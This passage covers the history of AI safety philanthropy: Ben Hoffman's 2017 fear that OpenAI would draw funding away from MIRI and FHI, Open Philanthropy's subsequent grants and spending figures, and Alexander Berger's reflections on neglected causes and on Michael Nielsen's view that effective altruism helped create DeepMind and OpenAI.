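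In 2017, Ben Hoffman feared in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would draw money and attention away from groups such as MIRI and FHI, which worked directly on superintelligence. But Open Philanthropy gave both groups much larger grants over the next three years. Its spending on technical AI safety later rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, so OpenAI's success, if anything, made safety funding easier to justify.

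Berger drew the same lesson in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He wrote that the first money in a neglected field can go especially far, and that some of his organisation's largest regrets were not funding neglected causes sooner. He did not discuss there whether any of the AI money did harm. He had taken that possibility more seriously in 2021, when he mentioned the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruism's concern about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but he thought the movement had given the idea too little attention.
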